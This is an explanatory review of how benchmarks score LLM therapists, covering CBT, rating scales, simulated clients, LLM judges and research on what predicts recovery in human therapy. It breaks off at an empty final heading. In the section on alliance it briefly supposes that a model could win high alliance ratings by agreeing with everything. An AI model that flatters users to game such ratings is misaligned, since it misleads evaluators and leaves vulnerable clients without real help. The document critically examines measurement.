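# How Well Benchmarks Measure the Clinical Skill of LLM Therapists

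## What counselling skill is and how it is scored

An LLM therapist is a large language model prompted, trained or sold to conduct counselling conversations. Some are general-purpose chatbots told to act as counsellors, while others have had extra training on counselling transcripts. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of client messages or client characters with a rule for scoring a model's replies. Most scores record how empathic and helpful the model sounds, or whether the client (usually played by a second language model) ends the session feeling better. The criteria come largely from research on human psychotherapy, in which clients and observers have rated therapists since at least the 1960s.

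A high score matters to a patient or a health service only if higher-scoring models also help people more. This depends on what the rating scales measure and how well a program can stand in for the client and the rater.

### What happens in a session

The structure of a session depends on the school of therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour, has one of the more fixed formats. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, outlines a CBT session that opens with a brief update and a check on the client's mood. The therapist and client then pick up from the previous session, agree on an agenda, review the client's homework, work through the agenda with frequent summaries, and set new homework. A typical course is 8 to 12 weekly sessions of about an hour.

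A format like this doesn't specify what the therapist is trying to do from minute to minute. For that, many builders of LLM therapists have drawn on Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, who divides helping into exploration, insight and action. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) explains that in exploration the helper builds a relationship and gets the client to tell their story, using open questions, restatements and reflections of feeling (putting into words the emotion the helper hears). In the insight stage, the helper offers a new view by pointing out a contradiction, interpreting, or talking openly about what is going on between the two of them. The action stage covers the change itself, such as rehearsing a new behaviour or making a decision. Hill's students learn not to apply the skills rigidly. Hill and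 her co-authors also note that a trainee can quickly learn to produce a grammatically correct reflection of feeling, but that using one well with a client is harder. This point is quite relevant to language models, which are very good at producing such sentences.

Motivational interviewing, a method that draws out the client's own reasons for change, follows a similar course. The article *Motivational Interviewing* describes an exploring phase in which the counsellor listens, asks open questions and mostly avoids planning action. The counsellor starts guiding only after this phase, for instance by asking how important a change is on a scale from 0 to 10, or by comparing the client's current behaviour with their values. The counsellor listens for "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing.

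Computer scientists altered Hill's scheme when they borrowed it. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of support conversations between crowdworkers. They replaced Hill's insight stage with "comforting" because reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings is difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers. They also left out the skill of challenging a client's irrational beliefs. This was a sensible precaution for the kind of support they had in mind, which friends and family give, but later papers have kept the substitution. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* (2026) still organises support into exploration, comfort and action, though it presents the scheme as an adaptation. *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* (2026) attributes the altered version to Hill. A model can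 do well on such a scheme without helping anyone to see themselves differently. Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, returned to Hill's original three stages.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Share Your Story?*, use "exploration" more broadly, for the stage at which therapist and client together uncover the client's experiences, emotions and patterns of thought. They regard it as the foundation of every school of counselling. It includes beliefs that the client has never put into words, some of which Hill would probably classify as insight. This wider sense is more useful for judging LLM therapists, because a conversation can be pleasant and seem helpful without this kind of exploration.

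### The cognitive model, through one client

CBT has an explicit account of what there is to uncover. The Beck Institute, a training centre named after CBT's founder, Aaron Beck, explains in a short statement, *Cognitive Model* (2021), that people's reactions to a situation depend on how they perceive it, and that distress often distorts this perception. According to a textbook chapter from Guilford Press (2024), it was once considered radical to claim that mistaken beliefs can lead to depression and that learning to think more accurately can relieve it.

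Kim and colleagues give a worked example from a set of case diagrams that experts had written. The client is a man with a history of substance abuse who has been through rehab. The *situation* is that he missed his alarm and woke up late for work. He thought "My whole day is written off now" and that he might as well do nothing. This was his *automatic thought*, which the situation set off without deliberation. He felt angry and irritated, called in sick, got drunk in the morning and had a fight with his girlfriend.

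The thought explains the day, and two further layers of the diagram explain why one late morning mattered so much to him. The deepest is a *core belief*, a deeply held view of oneself, others or the world, and his is "I am out of control". This leads to an *intermediate belief*, a rule, attitude or assumption, which in his case is that he can do nothing to change his situation. On this reading, he took the missed alarm as more proof of these beliefs.

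Suppose he types the thought about his day into a chatbot. It replies that this sounds like a rotten start and anyone would be frustrated, but that one late morning need not ruin the whole day, and he could ring his manager and pick one small task for the afternoon. This is a good reply by most standards. It is warm and sensible, and it contains much of the standard CBT procedure of cognitive restructuring, which *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* breaks into four steps: identify the automatic thought, work out how it is distorted, challenge the distortion, and rebut the thought. The man may well feel better and go to work. But his belief that he is out of control has not come up, and the exchange has given him no reason to doubt it, so the next lapse can set off the same sequence.

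The client is unlikely to raise the belief himself. Young and Beck (1980) observe in the *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* that patients can often identify their automatic thoughts readily, but most people are unaware of the assumptions underneath. The therapist therefore listens for a theme that recurs in several situations, reads the related thoughts back, and asks the client what general rule connects them. With this client, that might mean discussing the alarm together with the drinking and the trouble with his family. If he can't find the rule, the therapist may suggest one and ask whether it seems true to him, and should be ready for him to say it doesn't.

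Moving too fast would be a mistake too. Young and Beck warn against "clairvoyance", in which the therapist announces a thought that the client has not mentioned. A wrong guess sends the therapy in the wrong direction, and even a right one makes it harder for clients to learn to catch such thoughts when they are alone. They also place the work on underlying assumptions mostly in the later stages of therapy. A chatbot that answered the man's first message with a lecture on his need for control would be doing worse than the one that comforted him. Whether the warm reply was a failure of exploration depends on what comes after it, which a test of a single reply cannot show.

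Counselling skill also includes helping patients reason their own way to a conclusion, which Young and Beck's manual calls guided discovery. They describe a patient who ate a piece of candy while on a diet and concluded that she had no self-control at all. Rather than tell her that one lapse proves nothing, the therapist asked how often she had resisted. She put the ratio at about 100 to 1 and then conceded that she was not weak "through and through". In their counterexample, a student says he is stupid, and his therapist replies that he did well until last year and is probably exaggerating. Young and Beck compare that style to a high-pressure salesman's and list it among the most common errors trainees make. The chatbot's remark about one late morning is sensible and reads kindly, but it is closer to this style than to guided discovery.

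*A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* questions whether the layers describe what is in people's heads. It suggests that intermediate beliefs are hard to formulate and that perhaps nobody has ever held one. With a real client, the core belief is a clinician's hypothesis, open to revision. A benchmark that grades a model on finding a simulated client's core belief sets a more clearly defined task than the one therapists face, because somebody wrote that belief down in advance.

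### The rating instruments

Each instrument below has long been used with human therapists. The table lists who was meant to fill in each one. When the therapist is a language model, that person is often not the one who fills it in.

| Instrument | Who fills it in | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) | A trained observer of one session | The therapist's skill in CBT | 11 items, 0 to 6 each |
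| Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), short form | The client; therapist and observer versions exist | The bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks | 12 items, commonly 1 to 5 each |
| Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, empathy scale | The client | Whether the client feels understood | 12 items, −3 to +3 each, with no zero |
| Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code | A trained coder with a recording | What the counsellor does, utterance by utterance | Counts, plus overall ratings from 1 to 5 |
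| PHQ-9 | The client | Symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | 9 items, 0 to 3 each |

The CTRS is the most detailed of these on technique. An observer rates a single session and may work from a recording (Gordon, 2006). The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) has six items on general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five are specific to CBT, and two of them directly assess exploration. For *guided discovery*, a therapist who relies on debate or lecturing gets 0, and one who is especially adept at helping patients draw their own conclusions gets 6. For *focusing on key cognitions or behaviors*, a therapist gets 4 for working on a relevant thought when a more central one was available, and 6 for focusing on the most promising thoughts or assumptions. A therapist who dealt only with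 the missed-alarm client's ruined day might therefore get a 4.

However, a rater needs their own understanding of the client's case to award that 4 with confidence. Young and Beck tell raters to lower the item's score when that understanding strongly suggests that another focus would have been more fruitful. They concede that one session is a poor basis for judging how well a therapist has understood a case, though they believe this understanding is among the most important influences on a cognitive therapist's long-term effectiveness. Their most serious complaint about raters is the "halo effect", in which a rater who likes the therapist tends to give high marks on every item. The CTRS scores the therapist's skill rather than the results of therapy, and raters must disregard whether any change occurred when they score the items on strategy and technique.

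CTRS scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the scale has the same name, because its items and scoring vary. Miller (2022), in *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised*, keeps 11 items but has the rater complete a checklist and award 0 to 3 for each, which makes the maximum 33 instead of 66 and the pass mark 22. Kim and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, use only six of the original items and have a language model score them. Some criteria also can't be applied to text conversations. Miller reserves the top mark for understanding for therapists who convey it through gesture, tone and body language as well as words, and a session can score well on pacing only if it lasts 40 to 60 minutes.

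The WAI and the Barrett-Lennard scale measure counselling from the client's point of view. Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published the WAI in 1989 to measure the therapeutic alliance. Clients rate how often statements such as "I feel that counselor appreciates me" are true. Other statements cover whether the client and counsellor agree on what to work on and whether the sessions offer new ways of looking at the problem. Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's inventory dates from 1962. One of its 12 empathy items is that the counsellor "realizes what I mean even when I have difficulty in saying it", which comes close to exploration. Half of the 12 are worded negatively, for example that the counsellor's responses are so fixed and automatic that the client can't get through, and this catches people who agree with everything.

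The strength of these questions is that they are about a person's private experience, so it is odd to have an outsider answer them. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents both questionnaires in the client's first person but has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fill them in from the transcript. The client is also a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. The resulting score is GPT-4o's estimate of how understood a person would have felt in Qwen's place. It may still be informative, but it does not measure what Barrett-Lennard designed the questions to measure.

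Motivational interviewing is scored with coding manuals rather than questionnaires. A coder using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code listens to part of a session, usually 20 minutes, and classifies what the counsellor does as questions, simple reflections (which repeat what the client said), complex reflections (which add meaning to it), attempts to persuade, or confrontations. The coder also gives overall ratings for qualities such as empathy and partnership. The counts are used to calculate summary figures, the best known of which is the ratio of reflections to questions. A companion manual, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, also covers the client's speech, including change talk. Counting lets two coders check each other line by line, but it is less good at showing whether a particular question was the right one.

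Symptom questionnaires don't assess the therapist. On the PHQ-9, a client reports how often problems such as low mood, poor sleep or trouble concentrating have bothered them over the past two weeks, and the total runs from 0 to 27. An older counterpart is the Beck Depression Inventory, which Young and Beck expect the therapist to look at when setting the agenda. Of the measures in this list, symptom questionnaires come closest to measuring recovery, but one conversation can't change a PHQ-9 score much because the score covers two weeks of sleep and appetite. Benchmarks that score an outcome at the end of a chat use something quicker. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a conversation as effective if the person's distress, on a scale from 1 to 5, is lower afterwards than before. The man with the missed alarm would probably report such a drop after the warm reply, but his PHQ-9 score might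 not be lower a month later.

### Skill and safety in a crisis

None of these instruments scores what a therapist does when a client is in danger. Safe conduct in a crisis means noticing that a client may be thinking of suicide, may hurt someone, or is losing touch with reality, asking about it directly, and bringing in human help if necessary. The CTRS has no item for this, though Young and Beck mention suicidal wishes as one consideration in deciding which problem to address first. The last question of the PHQ-9 concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, but it measures the client's state, not the therapist's response.

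A model can be good at counselling and bad at handling crises, or the reverse, so a high score on one is no evidence of skill at the other. A model might explore a client's beliefs skilfully over many sessions but miss a veiled reference to an overdose. Another might pass a test of crisis conduct by answering every mention of despair with a helpline number, yet never explore a client's beliefs. Average performance is a reasonable summary of counselling skill, but in a crisis the rare failure matters most, and an average over hundreds of ordinary conversations hides it.

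### Simulated clients and LLM judges

Real clients are scarce, private and slow to recover, and trained raters are expensive. Most benchmarks that test whole sessions therefore replace both with language models. A *simulated client* is a model instructed to play a person seeking counselling, and an *LLM judge* is a model that scores a reply or a session against written criteria. In Madani and Srihari's procedure, for example, software draws a problem from a list of 50, such as eviction or burnout, and combines it with an age, an occupation, a life history and personality traits to make a role card. GPT-4o plays the role in two sessions of at most 20 turns, one with each model being compared. A judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, reads both transcripts and decides which is better on each of nine criteria, three for each of Hill's stages. Because such judges can favour whichever transcript comes first,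 it makes each decision twice, with the order reversed the second time, and differing decisions count as a tie.

Both models meet the same client under the same settings, which helps make the comparison fair. But the design measures exploration less well than the criteria suggest. The judge sees the two transcripts and the definition of a criterion but not the role card, so it can assess how invitingly a model asked about thoughts and feelings but can't identify what the client left unsaid. Some other benchmarks record the client's hidden beliefs and check which ones the therapist uncovered.

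### What a benchmark score relies on

To be useful, any of these scores needs predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts the outcome that matters, here a real client's improvement. A score from a simulated session has predictive validity only if three conditions hold. The simulated client must behave like a real one, at least in the ways that make therapy easy or hard. The judge must score the session as a competent clinician would. And clients of therapists whom clinicians rate highly must improve more than clients of therapists they rate poorly.

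Each link can be sound while another is broken. If simulated clients explain their deepest beliefs in their second message, a judge may agree perfectly with clinicians about the transcripts, but both will be rating a task that no therapist faces. If the clients are realistic and the judge agrees with clinicians, but clinicians' ratings have little to do with who gets better, the benchmark will accurately reproduce ratings of limited use.

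Moderate weaknesses also compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores from simulated sessions correlate with scores from real ones at 0.7, as do the judge's scores with the clinician's and the clinician's with recovery. Most researchers in this field would be pleased with any one of these correlations. But if the errors at each link are independent, the correlation between benchmark and recovery is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the benchmark accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in how clients fare. The errors may well not be independent. When the therapist, client and judge are all language models with similar training, they may share a bias towards the same fluent, validating style, and a model could then score well for reasons that don't apply in real therapy.

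Research on human trainees has had similar problems. Hill and colleagues list the weaknesses of older studies of counsellor training: trainees responded to written or taped clients, which does not produce the same results as helping an actual person; researchers often used the same scales for training and assessment, so trainers seemed to be teaching to the test; and few studies examined whether using a skill was related to how clients fared. Adopting a respected clinical scale therefore does not establish a benchmark's third link, between skill and client outcomes. A trial that gives an LLM therapist to patients and measures their symptoms does not depend on this chain, but it takes months and many volunteers, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results are available.

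## Which parts of human therapy go with recovery

Benchmarks borrow scales that researchers have studied in therapy with real clients since the 1970s. In these studies, researchers rated therapists or asked clients about them, then correlated the ratings with how the clients later fared. Some ratings are correlated with recovery, but more weakly than someone new to the field might expect.

### The therapeutic alliance

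Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent samples covering more than 30,000 clients. The average correlation between the alliance during therapy and the outcome at its end was 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. Only 2% of the samples pointed the other way. A further 23 samples of therapy by internet, e-mail, video or phone gave 0.275, so the finding does not seem to depend on sitting in the same room. (Alliance with a chatbot is a separate matter.)

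A correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome means that alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcome (0.28 squared). If both follow a bell curve, a client with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Replacing the invented 0.7 for the last link of the chain with 0.28 lowers the correlation between benchmark and recovery from 0.34 to 0.14, so the benchmark would account for about 2% of the variation in how clients fare.

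This arithmetic applies to single clients, but a benchmark ranks therapists. Clients differ in severity, money, family and luck, so even a perfect measure of a therapist's skill would explain little of any one client's outcome. Over hundreds of clients, those differences largely cancel out, and a small advantage per client can become a reliable difference between two therapists. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. According to a meta-analysis summarised in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, differences in alliance between therapists influence outcomes more than differences in alliance among one therapist's clients.

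After adjusting for overlapping results within studies, Flückiger and colleagues found that alliance correlated with outcome at 0.22 when measured in the first five sessions and at 0.30 when measured close to the end of therapy. Most benchmarks simulate a first meeting or something near it, so the lower figure, about 5% of the variance, is the relevant one. Flückiger and colleagues also found that clients' own ratings of alliance correlated with outcome at 0.25 and outside observers' ratings at 0.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is fairly encouraging for benchmarks that have an outsider, human or machine, rate alliance, although the observers in these studies were rating sessions with real clients.

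The same authors also caution that nobody can code a single response as "the alliance", because the alliance develops over many exchanges. They give an excerpt from a man's fifth session of CBT for generalised anxiety. He has to keep a diary of his thoughts and calls it "damned silly stuff". His therapist asks whether the silly part was the diary or the thoughts in it, without dropping the diary or insisting on it. The man starts talking about the "wild dog" he was before he married, and says he is a little afraid of that side of himself. The therapist then asks whether his wife is reading the diary. He has thought of discussing it with her but isn't sure he should. A rater would attribute this passage to a good alliance, but it is also high-quality exploration.

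### Does a good alliance cause recovery?

A client who feels better after two sessions is likely to think well of the therapist, so recovery could cause a good alliance rather than result from it. This may partly explain why alliance ratings from late in therapy correlate more strongly with outcome than early ones. An experiment would show which causes which, but it would be unethical to assign clients to a bad relationship with their therapist.

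Researchers have instead tried to rule out other explanations. Of the studies that Flückiger and colleagues collected, 66 also reported the correlation after adjusting for factors such as the client's initial severity and early improvement. The correlation was 0.22 with the adjustment and 0.25 without it, which was not a significant difference. Other research follows the same clients from session to session. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) pooled such data on individual clients and found that, over the first seven sessions, a better alliance was associated with milder symptoms, and vice versa. A 2014 study listed in *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* similarly found that the alliance predicted later change in depression and also followed earlier improvement.

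The alliance and recovery probably influence each other. That justifies teaching human therapists to build alliances, but it is a weaker reason to optimise a model on alliance ratings. Human therapists usually earn high ratings through other good work, such as the conversation about the diary, but a model could earn them by agreeing with everything, and the past correlation between ratings and recovery would then no longer apply. Flückiger and colleagues similarly advise clinicians that agreement on goals doesn't mean simply accepting the client's goals, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation.

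### Empathy, and counting its signs

Empathy predicts outcome about as well as the alliance does. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.28 across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Their 2011 analysis of 59 samples had found 0.31. Alliance and empathy, each with a correlation of 0.28, don't together explain 16% of the variance in outcome, because the two measures overlap. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a review of 53 studies, found that clients who form a good alliance also tend to have therapists who come across as empathic.

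Measures of perceived empathy, whether rated by the client, an observer or the therapist, predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, which is how correctly the therapist guesses what the client is feeling. This somewhat supports benchmarks that rate how empathic a reply seems. It also counts against the assumption that the therapist who reads clients most accurately is the best.

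The amount of empathic phrasing doesn't predict outcome. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of about 0.02 between reflections and any kind of benefit. The correlation was close to zero for the client's next remark, the client's view of the session and the outcome of therapy, and complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were slightly higher for summaries (0.15) and reflections of the client's own reasons for changing (0.12), but neither was statistically significant. The analysis may have biased the average towards zero by entering 0 wherever a study had reported only that a result was not significant, but the findings were still remarkably uniform.

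Their explanation is that reflections help when they are well timed and accurate and when the therapist corrects the bad ones. Counting reflections doesn't measure any of this. They follow one client, whom they call Paula, through two exchanges. In the first, her therapist makes an ambitious guess about her self-criticism. Paula is silent, sighs heavily, waits almost nine seconds and says no. In the second, near the end of therapy, the therapist sums up how she has begun to stand up for herself without driving people away, and she agrees while the therapist is still speaking. A coder would record a reflection both times. They found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists deliver reflections.

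This is a problem for benchmarks that borrow the ratio of reflections to questions from motivational interviewing, because the ratio rewards something that language models do easily and that has no demonstrated connection with recovery. The transcript of a text chat would also leave out Paula's sigh and her nine seconds of silence.

### Following the manual, and doing it well

The CTRS comes from a different line of research, on how well therapists carry out a specific treatment. Researchers separate *adherence*, the extent to which a therapist uses the prescribed techniques, from *competence*, the skill with which the therapist uses them. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber reviewed 36 studies in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (2010) and found correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither of them significant. They wrote that both may play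 little role in symptom change, but urged caution because the findings varied so much from study to study.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022), a larger update, included 62 studies and found a stronger association between competence and outcome. Adherence still had no significant association with outcome, at 0.06, but competence correlated at 0.17 across 32 samples and 4,082 clients. However, most of those competence analyses treated every client as independent, even though each therapist had treated several of them and some therapists get better results whatever their technique. In the seven studies that took this grouping into account, with only 517 clients between them, the correlation was 0.03. Its confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.21, is too wide to confirm or refute the figure of 0.17.

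The CTRS does best in cognitive therapy, the treatment it was designed for. In Power and colleagues' breakdown, competence had its strongest positive association with outcome in cognitive therapy. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies that found an association of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In addiction treatment, the association was negative. For children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a small correlation between adherence and outcome, just under 0.10, and no significant correlation for competence.

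These studies probably underestimate how strongly competence correlates with outcome. Muse (2013) notes that raters often disagree about a therapist's competence, and unreliable ratings weaken any correlation. Therapists in clinical trials also resemble one another, because researchers select, train and supervise them to a common standard. If competence correlated with outcome at 0.4 among all practising therapists, and selection and supervision halved the spread of competence in a trial, the correlation within the trial would be only about 0.21. LLM therapists may well vary more in competence than therapists in a trial, at least when a benchmark compares a small, cheap model with the best available. Among the top few models, the spread may be as narrow as in any trial.

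Power and colleagues excluded studies that rated competence from role plays, and Flückiger and colleagues excluded studies without real clinical samples. So neither set of correlations comes from simulated sessions like those in benchmarks.

### Evidence on exploration itself

Most of the measures above concern how the client and therapist get on, or how closely the therapist keeps to a method. There is less research on whether clients come to understand something new, but the results are at least as strong. In *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, Jennissen, Huber and colleagues (2018) pooled 23 results from 1,112 clients and found that insight correlated with outcome at 0.31. By insight they meant, roughly, a client's grasp of how past and present experience, habits in relationships, and symptoms are connected. As with the alliance, the direction of influence is uncertain,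 since people may find it easier to make sense of their lives once they feel better.

| What researchers measured | Source | Samples | Clients | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Jennissen and colleagues | 23 | 1,112 | 0.31 |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 295 | Over 30,000 | 0.28 |
| Empathy | Elliott and colleagues, 2018 | 82 | 6,138 | 0.28 |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 |
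| Competence, allowing for differences between therapists | Power and colleagues | 7 | 517 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Use of empathic reflections | Elliott and colleagues, 2023 | 22 | 1,734 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Insight happens in the client, and the most a therapist can do to encourage it, at least in CBT, is Socratic questioning, which guided discovery relies on. Braun, Strunk and colleagues (2015), in *Therapist Use of Socratic Questioning Predicts Session-to-Session Symptom Change in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, had observers rate this questioning in the first three sessions of 55 depressed adults. They compared each client's sessions with that same client's other sessions, so the result could not be due to some clients being naturally more reflective or less severely ill. When Socratic questioning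 was one standard deviation above the client's usual level, the client's score on the Beck Depression Inventory was about 1.5 points lower at the next session. That is a small change on a scale that runs to 63, but it took place over a single session. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for changes in the alliance. This is one modest study of a single treatment, and a therapist may ask more searching questions on days when the client is already doing better. Even so, it is more direct evidence for exploration than most of the popular scales can offer.

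### What clients keep from their therapists

Exploration is difficult because clients don't always say what is on their minds. Blanchard and Farber (2016), in *Lying in Psychotherapy*, surveyed 547 therapy clients online, and 93% said they had lied to their therapist. The most common lie, which 54% admitted, was to play down how bad they felt. Nearly a third had hidden or minimised thoughts of suicide. About 73% had lied about the therapy itself, for example by pretending to like the therapist's comments or to find the sessions more effective than they did. Common motives were politeness and fear of disapproval.

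The respondents volunteered for a survey on dishonesty, and a single lie in years of therapy was enough to count, so 93% overstates how much deceit there is in a typical session. The lies about therapy itself are more troubling for measurement. If clients flatter their therapists out of politeness, some of the warmth they report in alliance questionnaires is politeness too. A therapist who always believes clients who say "I'm managing" will often be wrong about the ones in most danger.

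Concealment is also a different problem from the core belief. The man who missed his alarm had probably never put into words his belief that he was out of control, so he wasn't hiding it. A client who hides suicidal thoughts knows he has them and has decided not to mention them. Good questions may bring out an unspoken belief, but learning about thoughts a client is hiding probably also takes trust, or else a direct question.

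### Empathy, exploration and the client's next words

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) studied disclosure in much finer detail, one turn of conversation at a time. They analysed transcripts of real sessions from a library published by Alexander Street. Their main analysis covered 119,233 utterances by 37 clients in 1,573 sessions. That was too many to code by hand, so they used language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash coded the emotions instead, after GPT-4o-mini had agreed poorly with people on fear, anxiety and depression.

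| Variable | What the model scored | Agreement with student raters |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Each therapist turn: 0 for no probing, 1 for a generic question, 2 for a specific question that names the client's experience | 0.73 |
| Empathy | Each therapist turn: warmth (0 to 2), understanding (0 to 2) and whether it contained a reflection, combined | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Disclosure | Each client turn: impersonal, personal but not sensitive, or intimate | 0.78 |
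| Emotion | Each client turn: nine emotions, 1 to 5 each | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Rapport | The previous session: four items on the bond from an observer's version of the WAI, 1 to 7 each | 0.81 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters were trained students with some background in psychology, not clinicians.

Clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist turn with more empathy or more exploration. A rise of one standard deviation in either went with a rise of 0.086 standard deviations in disclosure. Rapport in the previous session had no association with disclosure (coefficient −0.003). In a second version of the analysis, all the predictors together explained about 1% of the variation in disclosure. There were so many utterances that even a tiny association would be statistically significant.

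The result for rapport is weaker evidence than it looks. The model judged the bond from a transcript, as an observer would, and Chen and colleagues point out that observers and clients often see the relationship differently. The researchers also standardised every measure within each client, so the analysis cannot show whether clients with better relationships disclose more than other clients. The positive results are also open to doubt, because the analysis did not account for what the client had said just before the therapist spoke. A client already describing a painful divorce is likely to get an empathic, probing reply, but would probably have kept describing the divorce whatever the therapist said.

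After empathic or exploratory turns, clients expressed more sadness, fear, anxiety and depression (0.118 for empathy and 0.078 for exploration) and slightly less enjoyment. These effects are also small, and the study had no data on whether the clients recovered. But if exploration tends to bring out painful feelings, a benchmark that rewards models for improving a client's mood within a single session may penalise those that explore.

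### A test that forecasts outcomes

Human psychotherapy has one test that works much as a benchmark should. Timothy Anderson, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues developed the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills test, in which therapists watch short clips of difficult clients. One client is angry and says the therapist can't help, another is silent and withdrawn, a third cares only about the therapist's opinion, and a fourth is controlling and blames everyone else. The clip stops at set points, and the therapist answers aloud as if the client were in the room. Trained raters score the recorded answers for qualities such as verbal fluency, persuasiveness, hopefulness, warmth and empathy.

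*Therapist Effects* (Anderson, Ogles and colleagues, 2009) compared the test scores of 25 therapists at a university counselling centre with the progress of the 1,141 clients they had seen. Clients of higher-scoring therapists improved more. The therapists' answers to a questionnaire about their own social skills did not predict how much their clients improved.

In that study, experience with clients could have produced both the skills and the results. *A Prospective Study of Therapist Facilitative Interpersonal Skills as a Predictor of Treatment Outcome* (Anderson, McClintock and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested 44 trainees in the first weeks of their course and looked at therapies they conducted more than a year later. Higher scores went with better outcomes in therapies of up to eight sessions, but the advantage was not clear in longer ones. *Therapist Facilitative Interpersonal Skills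 and Training Status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2016) selected 23 therapists for their high or low scores. Some were doctoral students in clinical psychology, and others came from fields with no training in therapy. Each saw two clients for seven sessions. The high scorers' clients improved more, while training made a negligible difference.

These studies are small and come largely from the group that devised the test, and many of the clients were students. But they show that therapists' brief answers to standardised clients can predict how real clients fare, which is encouraging for people who build benchmarks from short replies.

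This result may not hold for language models. The test is spoken, so raters hear hesitation and irritation as well as words, and it may partly measure whether a therapist stays composed under attack. Language models write fluent, warm and hopeful text however hostile the client's message is. Nearly all of them would probably score well on several of the qualities the test rates, so those scores could not be used to distinguish good LLM therapists from bad ones. Repeating Anderson's research with LLM therapists would mean scoring a couple of dozen models, assigning each one dozens of real clients, and checking whether the clients of the higher-scoring models improved more.

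## Exams and ratings of single written replies

The easiest benchmarks to run involve no continuing conversation. The model either takes an exam or answers one message, and in the second case someone rates the answer. Ratings of single answers led to the early claims that chatbots are more empathic than professionals. In Anderson's video test, therapists' brief answers predicted how their clients would do. This is some reason to take short responses seriously, although the test used people's spoken answers rather than models' written ones.

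### What exam questions can show

Two early benchmarks, PsyEval (2023) and CBT-Bench (2024), combined exam questions with harder tasks. CBT-Bench starts with multiple-choice questions about CBT, then has the model name the distortion or core belief behind a patient's written statement, and finally has it reply to difficult moments in therapy. Models from 2024 recalled the theory well but did worse on the later stages. Because the statement already contains the evidence for the core belief, the naming task doesn't test how well a model can get that evidence through exploration, which is a large part of the work in therapy.

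*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (2025) compared six language models with eight psychotherapists in training at Hannover Medical School, most of them in their second year. Both groups answered 20 multiple-choice questions, mostly on depression and on behavioural activation, a CBT treatment in which depressed people gradually take up rewarding activities again. They gained a point for every option correctly ticked or left blank and lost one for every mistake, so the maximum score was 100 and random ticking would average zero. The models averaged 61 and the trainees 52, equivalent to judging about 80% and 76% of the options correctly. The difference was not statistically significant. The models answered in April and May 2024 and included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus.

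The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials before taking the test again. Their exam score rose by less than three points, but experts' ratings of how closely their written answers to therapy scenes followed the treatment rose from 2.79 to 3.54 out of 5. With only eight people, neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the results fit the idea that knowing about a treatment and carrying it out are partly separate abilities.

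Exams are more useful for ruling models out than for recommending them. A model that fails questions about behavioural activation shouldn't be delivering it, but a high mark mainly shows that a model can recall textbook material. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab argue that exam-style questions in medical benchmarks mostly test factual recall and leave out the ambiguity of real decisions, particularly in mental health care.

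### Chatbots against physicians and therapists

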